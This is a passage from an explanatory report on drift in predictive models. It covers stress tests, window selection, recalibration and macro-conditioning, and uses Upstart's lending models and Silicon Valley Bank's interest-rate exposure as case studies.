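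With several variables, δ is a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm quickly finds the combination that does the most harm according to the formula. The analyst has to limit the size of the shift, or the answer may be absurd. Thams and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Without a limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The results are more informative with a limit. A small increase in testing slightly improves the model, while a large increase harms it, and a decrease harms it more than an increase of the same size in log-odds.

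They also tried the method on a classifier that guesses gender from artificial images of faces. They could change how often features such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups, which gave them 31 numbers to vary. Over 100 simulations, they compared their search with one based on reweighting:

| | Second-order formula | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
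| Predicted accuracy under the worst shift found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Actual accuracy under that shift | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Average time for the search | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The formula found the more harmful shift in 96% of the simulations. Reweighting predicted a worse result but found a milder shift, apparently because its search tended to select shifts with noisy estimates.

This was a favourable test because the shifts were small and the researchers had built the environment themselves. Thams and colleagues warn that if the specified shifts leave out important real-world changes, the worst case will look too good and may create false confidence. The method also requires data on every variable that shifts. If an interest rate never moved in the data, its covariance with the loss is zero, and the method would show no sensitivity to it.

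### Simulating a change in causes

A third approach is to build a simulation of the environment and alter it. Where scientists understand the environment well, the simulation can produce conditions far outside the training data, as in the test of AI weather models on a simulated 2049. But no laws of physics describe how borrowers or patients behave, so an analyst has to infer the causes of their behavior from data.

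*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* does this for a survey of mental health among technology workers. The model under test, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, predicts whether a person has sought treatment. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. An algorithm inferred from the survey which variables influence which. The researchers added a few restrictions, such as that nothing in the survey can influence a person's age.
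2. They fitted an equation for each variable, with its causes as inputs, and checked that the equations generated realistic data.
3. They weakened one link in 20 small steps and generated new data at each step.
4. They ran the unchanged model on the new data.

In their main scenario, people whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek professional help and try to help themselves instead. The researchers weakened the link between interference and treatment by up to 50%. They set the minimum acceptable precision, the share of predicted cases that are correct, at 70%. Some of the results were:

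| Link weakened by | Precision | Share of actual cases found (recall) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 0.847 |
| 15% | 68.3% | 83.6% | 0.827 |
| 25% | 70.7% | 83.9% | 0.844 |
| 35% | 71.7% | 78.9% | 0.781 |
| 50% | 68.8% | 73.3% | 0.743 |

The individual figures fluctuate because each step had only 500 cases. The paper uses a smoothed curve to estimate the breaking point at a weakening of about 35%. Across 50 repeats of the simulation, the average was 33%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 44%. The paper recommends treating the breaking point as a rough order of magnitude.

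Three kinds of monitor that track only the data gave no reliable warning. Two detected nothing meaningful. The third raised an alarm in 14 of the 21 steps (including the starting point), which the paper attributes to sampling noise across 22 inputs. These alarms were more common in the second half of the simulation, but the drift could not have caused them because the simulation did not change the process that generates the inputs.

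A monitor with access to true outcomes did better, depending on how long it had to wait:

| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | step 6 (link weakened by 15%) |
| One week | step 10 (link weakened by 25%) |
| One month | none |
| One year | none |

The last two rows are weak evidence about slow drift. At 300 cases a day, the whole simulation lasts about five weeks, so outcomes that take a year could not arrive before it ended. If the link had weakened over ten years, a monitor with a one-year delay would have had a good chance of detecting the change.

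The simulation is more useful for showing which relations matter. The researchers weakened the links for the five inputs that contributed most to the model's predictions, and only work interference had a breaking point within the tested range. A standard importance ranking could not have shown that weakening the links for the other four was harmless. The researchers also tried a cruder test, randomly shuffling the work-interference values. Precision fell to 54.5% because shuffling destroys every relation involving that variable, so the test exaggerates the damage from a change in just one relation.

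The inferred causes may be wrong. The researchers repeated the test with three other causal diagrams, one of them deliberately implausible, and the breaking point stayed between 30% and 40%. This is reassuring about small mistakes in the diagram but less so about missing variables, because all four diagrams came from the same survey and the method assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two measured ones. The equations also assume linear relationships, which may not hold far from the original data.

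A diagram inferred from the data cannot include a variable that never changed. For a loan model fitted in years of steady interest rates, the analyst would have to add the interest rate by hand and estimate the strength of its effect from older records or other countries. The test also doesn't show when the model will reach its breaking point or how likely that is. A lender might learn that its model fails once a certain link in the diagram weakens by 35%, without knowing how far interest rates would have to rise to weaken it that much.

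### Whether a rough answer is worth having

Even a perfect simulation can test only the scenarios people choose, and they tend to choose ones that resemble the last crisis. In its severe scenario for 2022, the Federal Reserve described a deep recession in which continued remote work pushed down office prices, much like an extension of the pandemic. After rising interest rates had already caused damage, the Basel Committee extended its rate data to the end of 2023 so that the shocks would reflect the latest movements. In its rules, the Committee tells banks to consider new risks that past episodes may not cover, but it cannot identify those risks for them.

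Reverse stress tests offer some protection because they start from a loss and work back to what could cause it. A lender that searches for anything that could wipe out its profit may find that a rise in interest rates would, even if nobody expects one. The search still has to include interest rates, so the lender should list the nearly constant variables first.

Another possible objection is that the sensitivity is too uncertain for such a test to be useful. Because interest rates barely moved during the lender's 36 months of data, its estimate of how much defaults rise with each one-point rise in rates could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. If it loses 60 cents on each defaulted dollar and defaults don't accelerate as rates rise, a rate rise of between 0.9 and 11 points would eliminate its profit, so the lender could be very fragile or almost completely safe.

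But even this rough answer is useful, because the lender learns that its good results so far are no evidence that it could survive a one-point rise. It therefore has reason to make shorter loans or hold more capital until it knows more. The lender can also estimate how much it would gain from better data. If older records contain ten times as much variation in interest rates, the estimate narrows to between 1.8 and 2.2, and the breaking point to between 1.5 and 1.9 points. The lender can compare this range of breaking points with past changes in rates and decide what to do.

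A rough figure does harm when people mistake it for a precise one. SVB's less conservative assumptions improved the results of its internal tests and, according to the Federal Reserve, masked some of its risks. A lender could also hide risk by reporting only the 11-point end of its range. Whoever runs the test should therefore report the whole range and the assumptions behind it, and someone with no stake in the result should choose the scenarios.

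## Retraining, recalibrating and conditioning on the economy

An organisation can update an exposed model in three ways. Retraining refits the whole model to newer data. Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes. Macro-conditioning either gives the model the state of the economy as an input or adjusts the model's output to account for it. Retraining and recalibration both rely on recent outcomes, so the organisation has to decide how far back the data should go.

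### How much recent data to use

More data reduce random error, but in a drifting environment the older data are out of date. Suppose an analyst wants to know the current value of a mean that moves by δ with every new observation, and each observation also contains random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of the last w observations lags about w/2 steps behind, so its expected squared error is about

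δ²w²/4 + σ²/w

The first term comes from drift and the second from noise. Their sum is smallest at

w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the best window is about 27 observations:

| Observations averaged | Error from drift | Error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 27 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

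Even the best window leaves an error of 0.24. This error is proportional to the cube root of δ, so the drift has to be eight times slower to halve it.

A cube root also appears in the theory of learning under drift. Let Δ be the most that the distribution of the data can change between one observation and the next, and let ν (the VC dimension) measure how flexible a family of yes-or-no classifiers is. The extra error due to noise and drift is of the order of (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method can guarantee a better rate. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace this result to Long's *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (1998). Leaving out constants, a family with ν = 10 and a drift of 0.0001 per observation needs a window of about 1,000 cases and has an extra error of about 0.1. If ν is 80, the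 window doubles to about 2,000 cases and the extra error to about 0.2. A more flexible model therefore has to use older data and still has a larger extra error, which is an argument for updating as few numbers as possible.

Both formulas require the speed of the drift, which the analyst seldom knows. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not need it. It starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window as long as the data in the current and doubled windows look alike. When the difference exceeds a tolerance that shrinks as the window grows, it stops and uses the current window. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, provided the observations are independent.

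The constant matters in practice, though. In the example above, even a tolerance of 4/√w, which omits some of the algorithm's safety margins, would let the window grow to 128 observations, and the error would be about 0.65 instead of 0.24.

Label delay adds an error that changing the window cannot remove. If outcomes arrive 100 observations late, the best window shrinks to about 10 and the error rises to 1.1, nearly all of it due to the delay. An analyst who believes the drift is steady can fit a trend line and extend it to the present. This removes the lag, but the estimate will overshoot if the trend reverses.

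### What each kind of update repairs

Take the loan-scoring model after higher interest rates have raised defaults in both groups of borrowers. The simplest recalibration, a constant shift on the log-odds scale like the one for the LendingClub loans, gives:

| | Low-debt borrowers | High-debt borrowers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| After recalibration | 14.9% | 40.3% | 20% |
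| Actual default rate | 16% | 36% | 20% |

Recalibration corrects the average, but the lender now charges high-debt borrowers too much and low-debt borrowers slightly too little. Retraining could correct both groups, given enough recent outcomes.

Recalibrating a model takes far less data than retraining it. About 6,100 outcomes are enough to estimate a default rate of 20% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A lender retraining a model with hundreds of inputs can usually get enough outcomes only by including older loans.

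| Update | What it repairs | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The general level of risk | A few thousand recent outcomes | Errors between groups remain |
| Retraining | The level and the relations between inputs and outcomes | Many recent outcomes | The model learns from a temporary regime or from faulty data |
| Macro-conditioning | The level of risk, possibly before outcomes arrive | Past data in which the economy varied | The model extrapolates badly or reacts to noise |

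Macro-conditioning is the only one of the three methods that can adjust predictions before outcomes are known, but it depends on a good estimate of the economy's effect. Suppose a three-point rise in interest rates adds six points to the default rate of the lender with 36 months of steady rates. The lender's estimate of this effect is so uncertain that the model's correction could be as small as 0.9 points or as large as 11. At either extreme, the corrected prediction is off by about five points, only slightly better than the six-point error without a correction.

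Automation with a scheduled script or an AI agent can speed up all three. It could shorten the six months that the lender in the label-delay example needs to approve a new model, but not the 12-month wait for outcomes.

### Upstart's losses after the pandemic stimulus

Upstart is a US company that uses machine learning to assess applicants for personal loans, which banks and investors then fund. In August 2022, its chief executive at the time wrote that government stimulus payments during the pandemic had greatly reduced defaults on most types of loan, including Upstart's, in 2020, and that the end of the stimulus in late 2021 had greatly increased them (Girouard (2022), in *Update on Upstart’s Credit Performance and Funding Model*).

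A lender that simply retrained its model during this period could have made its later predictions worse. Suppose a group of borrowers normally defaults at a rate of 8%, but stimulus lowers the rate to 6%. A model retrained on those months would predict 6%. If conditions then worsened and the rate rose to 12%, the retrained model would be off by six percentage points, while the older model, which predicts 8%, would be off by four.

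Girouard maintained that Upstart's model was still working. Across almost two million loans, its risk grades separated good borrowers from bad ones five times as precisely as the standard FICO credit score, by the company's own measure, and he was confident that the model had never been more accurate. But he also reported that, of the quarterly cohorts sold to institutional investors from 2018 to 2021, 12 were likely to beat their target returns and five to miss them. (Those years contain only 16 quarters, so the count is off by one.)

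Both statements can be true, since ranking and calibration are separate. Girouard said an investor who had put the same amount into every cohort could expect a gross return of 9.8% a year, against the company's target of about 8%. That average is a poor guide to the return of an investor who bought mostly late cohorts.

Rating agencies provide independent evidence on losses. Morningstar DBRS first expected Upstart Securitization Trust 2022-1, a pool of loans, to lose 14.65% of its value over its life. By February 2024 the pool had already lost 21.11%, with 38% of the balance still outstanding, and the agency raised its forecast to 33.75%. Three pools from 2021 also lost more than the agency first forecast. These forecasts were the agency's own, so both it and Upstart underestimated the losses.

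KBRA (2026), another rating agency, reported that one of the three 2021 pools had repaid all its notes in full, and later reported the same of a second. Such notes have a cushion that absorbs losses first, so they can be repaid in full even if the loans do worse than expected.

The agencies' figures confirm that the level of risk was badly underestimated in at least one pool. They don't test the ranking. The main evidence for that is Upstart's own table of defaults. The level mattered more to investors, and some stopped buying. Upstart forecast that its revenue would fall by 25% in one quarter, which Girouard attributed to lenders and investors becoming more afraid of losses.

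### Separating the borrower from the economy

Upstart responded by creating the Upstart Macro Index, which measures the economy's effect on defaults. Co-founder Paul Gu said in a company podcast that the index is meant to show how a lender's delinquency rate would change over time if it kept lending to the same kind of people (Upstart). No lender has identical customers every year, so Upstart uses a "reference model" to predict how its actual borrowers would behave in a constant economy.

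With the two groups of borrowers from the loan example, whose normal default rates are 10% and 30%, the calculation would be:

| | Share with high debts | Expected defaults in a normal economy | Actual defaults | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 20% | 14% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Riskier customers | 50% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Worse economy | 20% | 14% | 21% | 1.5 |

A plain default rate is a poor guide to the economy. In the second row, it rises by six points only because the lender has riskier customers, while the index doesn't change.

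Upstart's real models use calendar time along with thousands of variables about borrowers and loans, according to Upstart (2026). The company compares the models' predictions for different dates and attributes the differences to the economy. The models predict how borrowers move between stages of delinquency each month, so the company doesn't have to wait for defaults, which come three to five months after a first missed payment.

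The index reading for September 2026 was 1.50, meaning that the economy was making defaults about 50% more common than the long-run average for the same borrowers. A group that would normally default at 8% would default at 12%. This does not mean that Upstart's loans were losing 50% more than planned, because loans are priced for an expected index level. In Gu's example, a loan is priced for an index of 2.0 and the index turns out to be 1.8, so defaults come in 10% below expectation even though the economy is poor by historical standards. Loans priced for an index of 1.50 will have about 10% more defaults than expected if the index rises to 1.65 and stays there. The lender can use the index to price new loans, but it remains exposed to such changes on loans it has already made.

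A calendar effect absorbs every change over time that the other variables miss. If Upstart began to attract borrowers who were riskier in ways it didn't record, the index would rise even in a stable economy. According to Upstart, the index has been above 1.0 since February 2022, peaked at 1.68 in January 2024 and stood at 1.53 in November 2026. Nearly five years above "normal" could reflect inflation and high interest rates, which the company says correlate strongly with the index. It could also mean that the baseline is too optimistic or that the borrowers have changed, and the index alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

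The latest reading is also uncertain. Upstart first published its April 2026 index as 1.46 (Upstart) but revised it to 1.43 a month later (Upstart), a change half as large as the rise from April to May. Since July 2026 the company has changed published readings only when it fixes errors or upgrades the model. This makes the series easier to follow, but outsiders can no longer see how far off the first estimates were.

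### The model that tightened too much

In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's model made the opposite mistake. The index rose by almost 0.2 and then fell back. In the meantime, the model approved fewer applicants, raised interest rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, according to the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

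Upstart made about 428,000 loans in the quarter, which implies roughly 2.1 million applications. At the earlier rate, it would have made almost 70,000 more. New marketing may have caused part of the gap, since Gu said it had also brought in people who were somewhat less likely to get a loan.

Girouard told analysts that the model was "maybe overreacting". Gu blamed part of the swing on sampling error, since Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the US population, even though the company has a lot of data. He said new techniques had cut this error by about half, and the company expected them to halve the unwanted monthly swings in its conversion rate.

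This is the same trade-off as in choosing a window. A model that relies on the last few weeks of payments will respond quickly to a real downturn, but also to noise. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but delays the response. Gu claims that Upstart reduced the noise without delaying the response, which is possible if the new techniques use the data more efficiently.

Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, but that depends on how much each error costs. The lender that earns $2.00 per $100 lent and loses 60 cents on each defaulted dollar gives up $2.00 per $100 when it turns away a good customer. It loses about as much by underestimating a customer's default rate by 3.3 percentage points. Small overreactions are therefore not obviously safer than small underreactions. His argument is stronger for large errors, because a lender can start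 approving people again next month but has to live with bad loans for years.

American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart originated $2.9 billion of loans, short of the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and that its shares fell 14.8%. A Jefferies analyst found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the overall market. Upstart said its existing loans were performing exceptionally well, a claim that can't be checked against the rating agencies' figures on the 2021 and 2022 pools.

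Upstart has faced lawsuits alleging both kinds of error. An investor suit from May 2022 alleged that its model could not adequately account for macroeconomic factors such as interest rates (Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse). In April 2026 another investor alleged that a newer version was too conservative and overreacted to bad economic signals (Bloomberg Government, *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks*, 2026). These are allegations, but they show how hard it is to make a model respond to the economy by the right amount.

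A single index can also hide differences between borrowers. On the same earnings call, the chief financial officer put the index at about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and said it was quite a bit higher for people with credit scores in the low to mid-700s. Applying one average to everyone would have overstated the risk of the subprime borrowers and understated that of the higher-scoring group.

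### Conditioning a mortgage model on unemployment and house prices

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) tested whether macro-conditioning would have helped in the financial crisis. The data were US mortgages from the archive of Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans. Twelve months into a loan, the model predicts whether the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within the next two years. Tan trained it on loans from 2004 and 2005 and tested it on loans from 2007 to 2009. The default rate was 1.3% for loans made in 2004 and 9.8% for those made in 2007.

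He used two public figures, the unemployment rate and the yearly change in house prices, and tried two ways of including them. One was to add them as ordinary inputs. In the other, they changed how the model summarised a borrower's payment history, including how fast old problems faded from the summary and how much each one counted. As a control, he replaced the two figures with calendar time. The table shows the changes in AUROC:

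| Addition to the model | Crisis loans | Loans from the same years as the training loans |
|---|---|---|
| Economic figures as ordinary inputs | −0.002 | +0.017 |
| Economic figures shape the payment summary | +0.015 to +0.021 | +0.014 |
| Calendar time shapes the payment summary | −0.021 and −0.046 | +0.013 and +0.015 |

An analyst who tested only on loans from the training years would have chosen the version with ordinary inputs, which did slight harm in the crisis. Unemployment in the training data ranged only from 4.4% to 5.6%, so the decision trees could not learn the effect of 10% unemployment. Using calendar time did even more harm, because the trend learned during the boom continued after the risk had peaked. Upstart has less of this problem because it keeps re-estimating its calendar effect from new payments instead of extending an old trend for years.

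The range of 0.015 to 0.021 comes from five runs with different random starting points, three of which Tan added after seeing the first results. He then repeated the test on loans from Freddie Mac, a similar company, with rules fixed in advance. The gain was smaller, 0.006 to 0.013, but appeared in all five runs. Tan treats this smaller gain as the confirmed effect. For loans from 2020 and 2021, the gain was about 0.005 at Fannie Mae and not clearly different from zero at Freddie Mac.

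The gain comes mainly from ranking borrowers across cohorts, which limits its use. Suppose an unconditioned model gives a 5% risk to one borrower from 2007 and another from 2009, although the first is twice as risky. Conditioning can put these two in the right order because it accounts for the different economies they faced. Tan found no clear improvement in ranking borrowers from the same cohort, even when he used figures for each state. A bank choosing between two applicants on the same day would therefore gain little. It would benefit mainly by lending less, or charging more, in bad years.

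Recalibration could also correct the difference between years, but only after crisis loans had begun to default. Conditioning on the economy corrected it before then, which is the method's main attraction for a lender that waits a long time for labels.

The financial effect was modest. In Tan's hypothetical case of approving the safest 80% of the crisis loans, the conditioned model would have avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 approvals. At a 90% approval rate, the benefit was no longer reliable. The exercise is also somewhat artificial, because the model needs a year of payment history, which no new applicant has, and selects from three years of loans at once.

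### When a model's decisions change its own data

Retraining relies on new data to track changes in the environment, but those data also contain the effects of the model's earlier decisions. Perdomo and co-authors named this problem "performative prediction" in 2020.

Suppose 8% of a lender's customers would default if it charged nothing extra for risk. The lender starts to set interest rates by predicted risk, and each predicted percentage point makes repayments harder and adds 0.25 points to the actual default rate. A model that predicts 8% produces a rate of 10%. The lender retrains, predicts 10%, raises its prices and gets 10.5%. The next round gives 10.6%, and the process settles at

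8% ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 10.7%

The default rate has risen by a third, although the economy hasn't changed. A drift test would correctly detect concept drift, but the lender caused it. The final model is perfectly calibrated, but its prices may not be sensible, because they helped cause the defaults it predicts. If each percentage point in the predicted rate added a point or more to the actual rate, the predictions would keep rising with every round.

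Macro-conditioning can suffer from the same feedback when the lender measures the economy through its own loans. If a high index leads to higher interest rates, and those rates cause more defaults, the next index will be higher too, unless the reference model fully accounts for the cost of each loan. Public statistics such as unemployment are less prone to this feedback because one lender hardly affects them.

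Feedback can also remove data. When a model approves fewer applicants, the lender sees fewer repayment outcomes, which makes the selective labels problem worse. Retraining then can't show that the stricter standard was a mistake unless the lender approves a random sample of the applicants the model rejects. A lender can also vary its interest rates slightly at random to measure how much they add to defaults.

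### Limiting commitments and planning a fallback

Any update can be late or wrong, so an organisation also needs to limit how much depends on the model at any time. It can shorten its commitments, cap their total value, or keep the right to change their terms. If Zillow had capped its holdings at 3,000 homes, each percentage point of forecasting error would have cost it about $12 million instead of $40 million. But a company with such a cap loses business in the years when the model works.

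Some limits only move the risk to someone else. A lender that offers floating-rate loans can earn more when market rates rise, but borrowers' payments go up just when they may be least able to afford them, and some will default. Similarly, Upstart's funding partners could stop buying its loans at will in 2022, which protected them and hurt the company. Girouard responded by seeking long-term commitments from investors. These give Upstart steadier funding, but they commit investors to funding loans that its model has not yet approved.

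A fallback rule sets out in advance what an organisation will do if it stops trusting its model. Girouard described the opposite policy during the 2025 earnings call, saying "we don't overrule the model". That policy has some merit, because managers who intervene whenever they dislike the results may loosen credit at the worst time. A fallback rule also avoids this problem, and it still lets the organisation stop a faulty model.

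When the economy leaves the range covered by the training data, a lender would do better to limit its potential losses than to return automatically to an older or simpler model. It could, for example, halve new lending, shorten loan terms and price loans to cover the default rate in the stress test, leaving the choice of model open until enough outcomes have arrived to compare the models. In Tan's results, unemployment of 10% was far outside the training range, so an automatic return would have switched off the conditioned model just when it helped, in favor of an older model that was no better suited to such high unemployment.

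## Why organisations leave known exposures in place

A limit protects an organisation only if somebody acts on a breach. Silicon Valley Bank had limits on its long-term exposure to interest rates and breached them on and off from 2017. Its managers and regulators knew, but the exposure was still there when the bank failed. An organisation that uses predictive models can have the same problem if its drift alarm works but nobody is required to act on it.

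### Who knew what at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's long-term limits applied to the economic value of equity, which reflects losses from interest-rate changes immediately. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank exceeded those limits for most of the period between September 2020 and October 2022. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did. The board's own statement of acceptable risk contained only one interest-rate measure, the change in net interest income if rates gradually fell by one percentage point over a year. Directors who relied on that statement would have had no measure of the bank's exposure to rising rates.

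In April 2022, SVB changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. This raised the deposits' duration and so reduced the calculated mismatch with the assets, without any change to the bank's bonds. Amit Seru's simplified balance sheet shows how much such an assumption can change the estimated loss. With his liability duration of 0.2, a one-point rise in rates wipes out 48% of the bank's equity. Changing the duration to 2 lowers the calculated loss to 26%, even though the bank owns the same bonds.

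The Federal Reserve considered SVB's new assumption poorly supported because much of the deposit growth was recent and rapid rate rises shorten the duration of deposits. The bank breached its limits again as rates kept rising and customers moved money into accounts that paid interest.

SVB also had hedges that protected its income against rising rates. It began removing them in March 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started raising rates, and had removed them all by July. The yield curve had inverted (short-term yields were above long-term ones), which often precedes a recession, so managers worried more about falling rates than rising ones. Selling the hedges also brought in a profit. By July, management was considering adding hedges that would pay off if rates fell.

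Pay gave SVB's executives little reason to choose differently. Their cash bonuses and share awards depended on return on equity and total shareholder return, the Federal Reserve reports. For 2021, several executives, including the chief executive, kept their full incentives despite missing a goal to build up risk management. The board's pay committee decided against a cut because it feared that executives, who already earned less than peers at other banks, would leave. SVB paid some of the 2022 bonuses on the day it failed.

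The supervisors' record shows a similar gap between knowing and acting:

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 examination | SVB was breaching its limits and not following up | The examiner proposed a written advisory |
| 2021 examination | The breaches continued, and SVB was not testing its key assumptions | The examiner proposed an observation |
| January to April 2022 | SVB planned to assume longer-lasting deposits, and its own review found basic weaknesses | They documented no concerns |
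| June 2022 | A special report listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital | They kept the satisfactory rating for rate risk |
| November 2022 | Net interest income was falling while SVB's model predicted a rise | They issued a formal finding and planned a downgrade |

The bank failed before the downgrade reached it. Supervisors had also discussed a full examination of rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to 2023.

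A shortage of examiners explains part of the delay. While SVB was still in the programme for smaller banks, a single examiner covered interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and models too, in two to three weeks. SVB's rating for market risk also contributed. It had been satisfactory since 2018, and supervisors direct their effort to areas with poor ratings, so they did not look closely and had little evidence for a worse rating. A lender that never learns how its rejected applicants would have repaid has much the same problem, because it has little evidence that its rejections were wrong.

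Supervisors had many other problems to deal with at SVB. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. An interviewee told the Federal Reserve OIG that the supervisory team had proposed an in-depth review of rate risk but gave priority to serious problems with governance, controls and internal audit. A witness was harsher, arguing in the House Oversight Committee's *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023) that examiners were assertive enough but focused on compliance processes and immaterial risks.

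People at the Federal Reserve also weren't all looking at the same information. Its 2021 System Risk Report focused mainly on low interest rates and did not list rate risk among the top risks. Yet the Federal Reserve OIG found that the Board's risk and surveillance staff had begun to identify rising rates as a risk in the last quarter of 2020. In February 2023, staff told the Board of Governors that SVB's unrealised losses had equalled 110% of its capital the previous autumn. The briefing was for information and did not lead to a decision.

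### Whether other banks did the same

US banks as a whole hedged very little of their interest-rate risk. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that only 6% of US banking assets were hedged against it with derivatives. The paper incorporates an earlier one, *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023). More than three-quarters of the banks in the largest sample reported no material use of interest-rate swaps at the end of 2021, and those that used swaps hedged an average of 4% of their assets.

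Another 62 banks disclosed the duration of all their assets, including derivatives. The average was 4.6, so a two-point rise in rates would reduce the assets' value by 9.2%. Applied to the banking system's $24 trillion of assets, that loss is in line with the earlier estimate based on market prices.

SVB's hedging was not unusual before interest rates rose. It hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021, and Granja and colleagues found that riskier banks as a group hedged about as much as others or slightly less. By the end of 2022, SVB hedged 0.4% of its securities, and other risky banks had also cut their hedges during the year.

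Many banks, like SVB with its new deposit assumption, changed how they reported the exposure instead of reducing it. In 2021 and 2022 they moved nearly $1 trillion of securities from "available for sale" to "held to maturity", which kept an estimated $175 billion of later losses off their balance sheets. The practice was most common at fragile banks. Over 10% of banks with more than half their funding from uninsured deposits reclassified securities, compared with only 1% of banks with less than a fifth.

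A bank can have a good reason not to hedge, though. Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl (2021) argue in *Banking on Deposits* that the interest-rate risks of long-dated assets and cheap deposits offset each other. Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits and $100 of assets, and raises its deposit rate by only 0.3 points when market rates rise by one point. If $30 of its assets have floating rates and $70 have fixed rates, a one-point rise adds $0.30 a year to both income and costs, leaving profit unchanged. If the bank hedged by swapping its fixed income for floating income, its annual profit would fall by $0.70 for every one-point fall in rates.

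Drechsler and colleagues found that banks match the two sensitivities closely, and that their interest margins have been very stable as a result. But banks have to keep adjusting to maintain the match, because the sensitivities change over time (*Time-Varying Volatility of Bank Betas*, 2025).

The offset also requires depositors to stay and to keep accepting low rates. If competition forces the bank in the example to pass on 0.8 points instead of 0.3, a one-point rise costs it $0.50 a year. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues add in *Banking on Uninsured Deposits* that a run by uninsured depositors becomes more likely as rates rise, because the low-rate deposits the bank would lose are worth more to it. The protection seems to have held fairly well for the average bank, whose uninsured share of deposits fell only from 27% to 25% between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023 (*Hedging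 Deposit Run Risk Prior to the 2023 Regional Banking Crisis*, 2025).

Low hedging is therefore weak evidence of neglect at a bank with loyal, insured depositors, but much stronger evidence at SVB, where 94% of deposits were uninsured. The deposit argument also doesn't explain why risky banks cut their hedges as the danger grew. Outsiders had trouble telling the two kinds of bank apart because most US banks disclosed only how rate changes would affect earnings, as *Hear no EVE, see no EVE* observed after SVB's failure.

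### Competing explanations

Short-term incentives are the most obvious explanation. Granja and colleagues suspect that some weak banks were "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a bank has $1 of equity left, and dropping its hedge is equally likely to gain or lose $5. The shareholders end up with either $6 or nothing, so the gamble triples the expected value of their stake to $3. If the bank loses the $5, creditors and the deposit insurer bear the $4 that its equity can't cover.

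SVB's bonus rules and its profit from selling hedges fit this explanation, but nobody has shown that its managers reasoned this way. They may instead have believed that rates would fall. These incentives also can't explain the supervisors' delay, since the supervisors' pay did not depend on SVB's profits.

People may also leave exposures in place because they avoid bad news. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi tested this tendency in *The Ostrich Effect* (2009). Records showed that Scandinavian and American investors looked up their own portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. SVB's managers, however, kept calculating the unwelcome measure and commissioned research on the assumption behind it. Leaving the figures out of the 2022 annual filing kept the bad news from investors, while management already had it. Avoidance might better explain the board's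 behaviour, but the directors may never have known there was bad news to avoid.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On several space shuttle flights before the 1986 disaster, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. SVB's record from 2017 to 2021 fits this pattern well. The bank breached its limits, nothing bad happened, and examiners who saw the breaches treated them as minor.

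Those uneventful years were poor evidence of safety. A limit on exposure is meant to cap the damage if rates rise, so years without a rise don't show that it was unnecessary. If the chance of a large rise is 10% in any year, five years will pass without one 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Normalisation doesn't explain why SVB removed its hedges, though, because that was a new decision.

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins take a broader view in *Predictable Surprises* (2004), a book about disasters that leaders had enough information to foresee. In their account, leaders know a problem is getting worse, but fixing it would cost money now and bring an uncertain benefit later. SVB faced this choice in 2021, when moving into shorter bonds would have immediately reduced its income. The pay committee's worry about resignations is another example. But the theory combines psychological, organisational and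 political causes, so almost any disaster fits it afterwards. A fair test would also count the cases where leaders ignored a worsening problem and no disaster followed.

Finally, ignoring an alarm can be sensible if most alarms are false. In the benchmark that inserted artificial drift into real datasets, only 6% of the alarms from DDM, a widely used detector, were correct in the test that changed P(Y|X). At that rate, a team would have to investigate about 17 alarms to find one real drift. If each investigation costs $2,000, the team would spend about $33,000 per drift found.

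Whether an alarm is worth investigating depends on what the model controls. The lender's error on new loans had reached 3.04 percentage points when its alarm sounded. If it makes 1,000 loans of $10,000 a month and loses 60 cents on each defaulted dollar, another month at that error costs it about $180,000, so it should investigate every alarm. A shop that uses a model to choose which shoes to show first might reasonably ignore its alarms.

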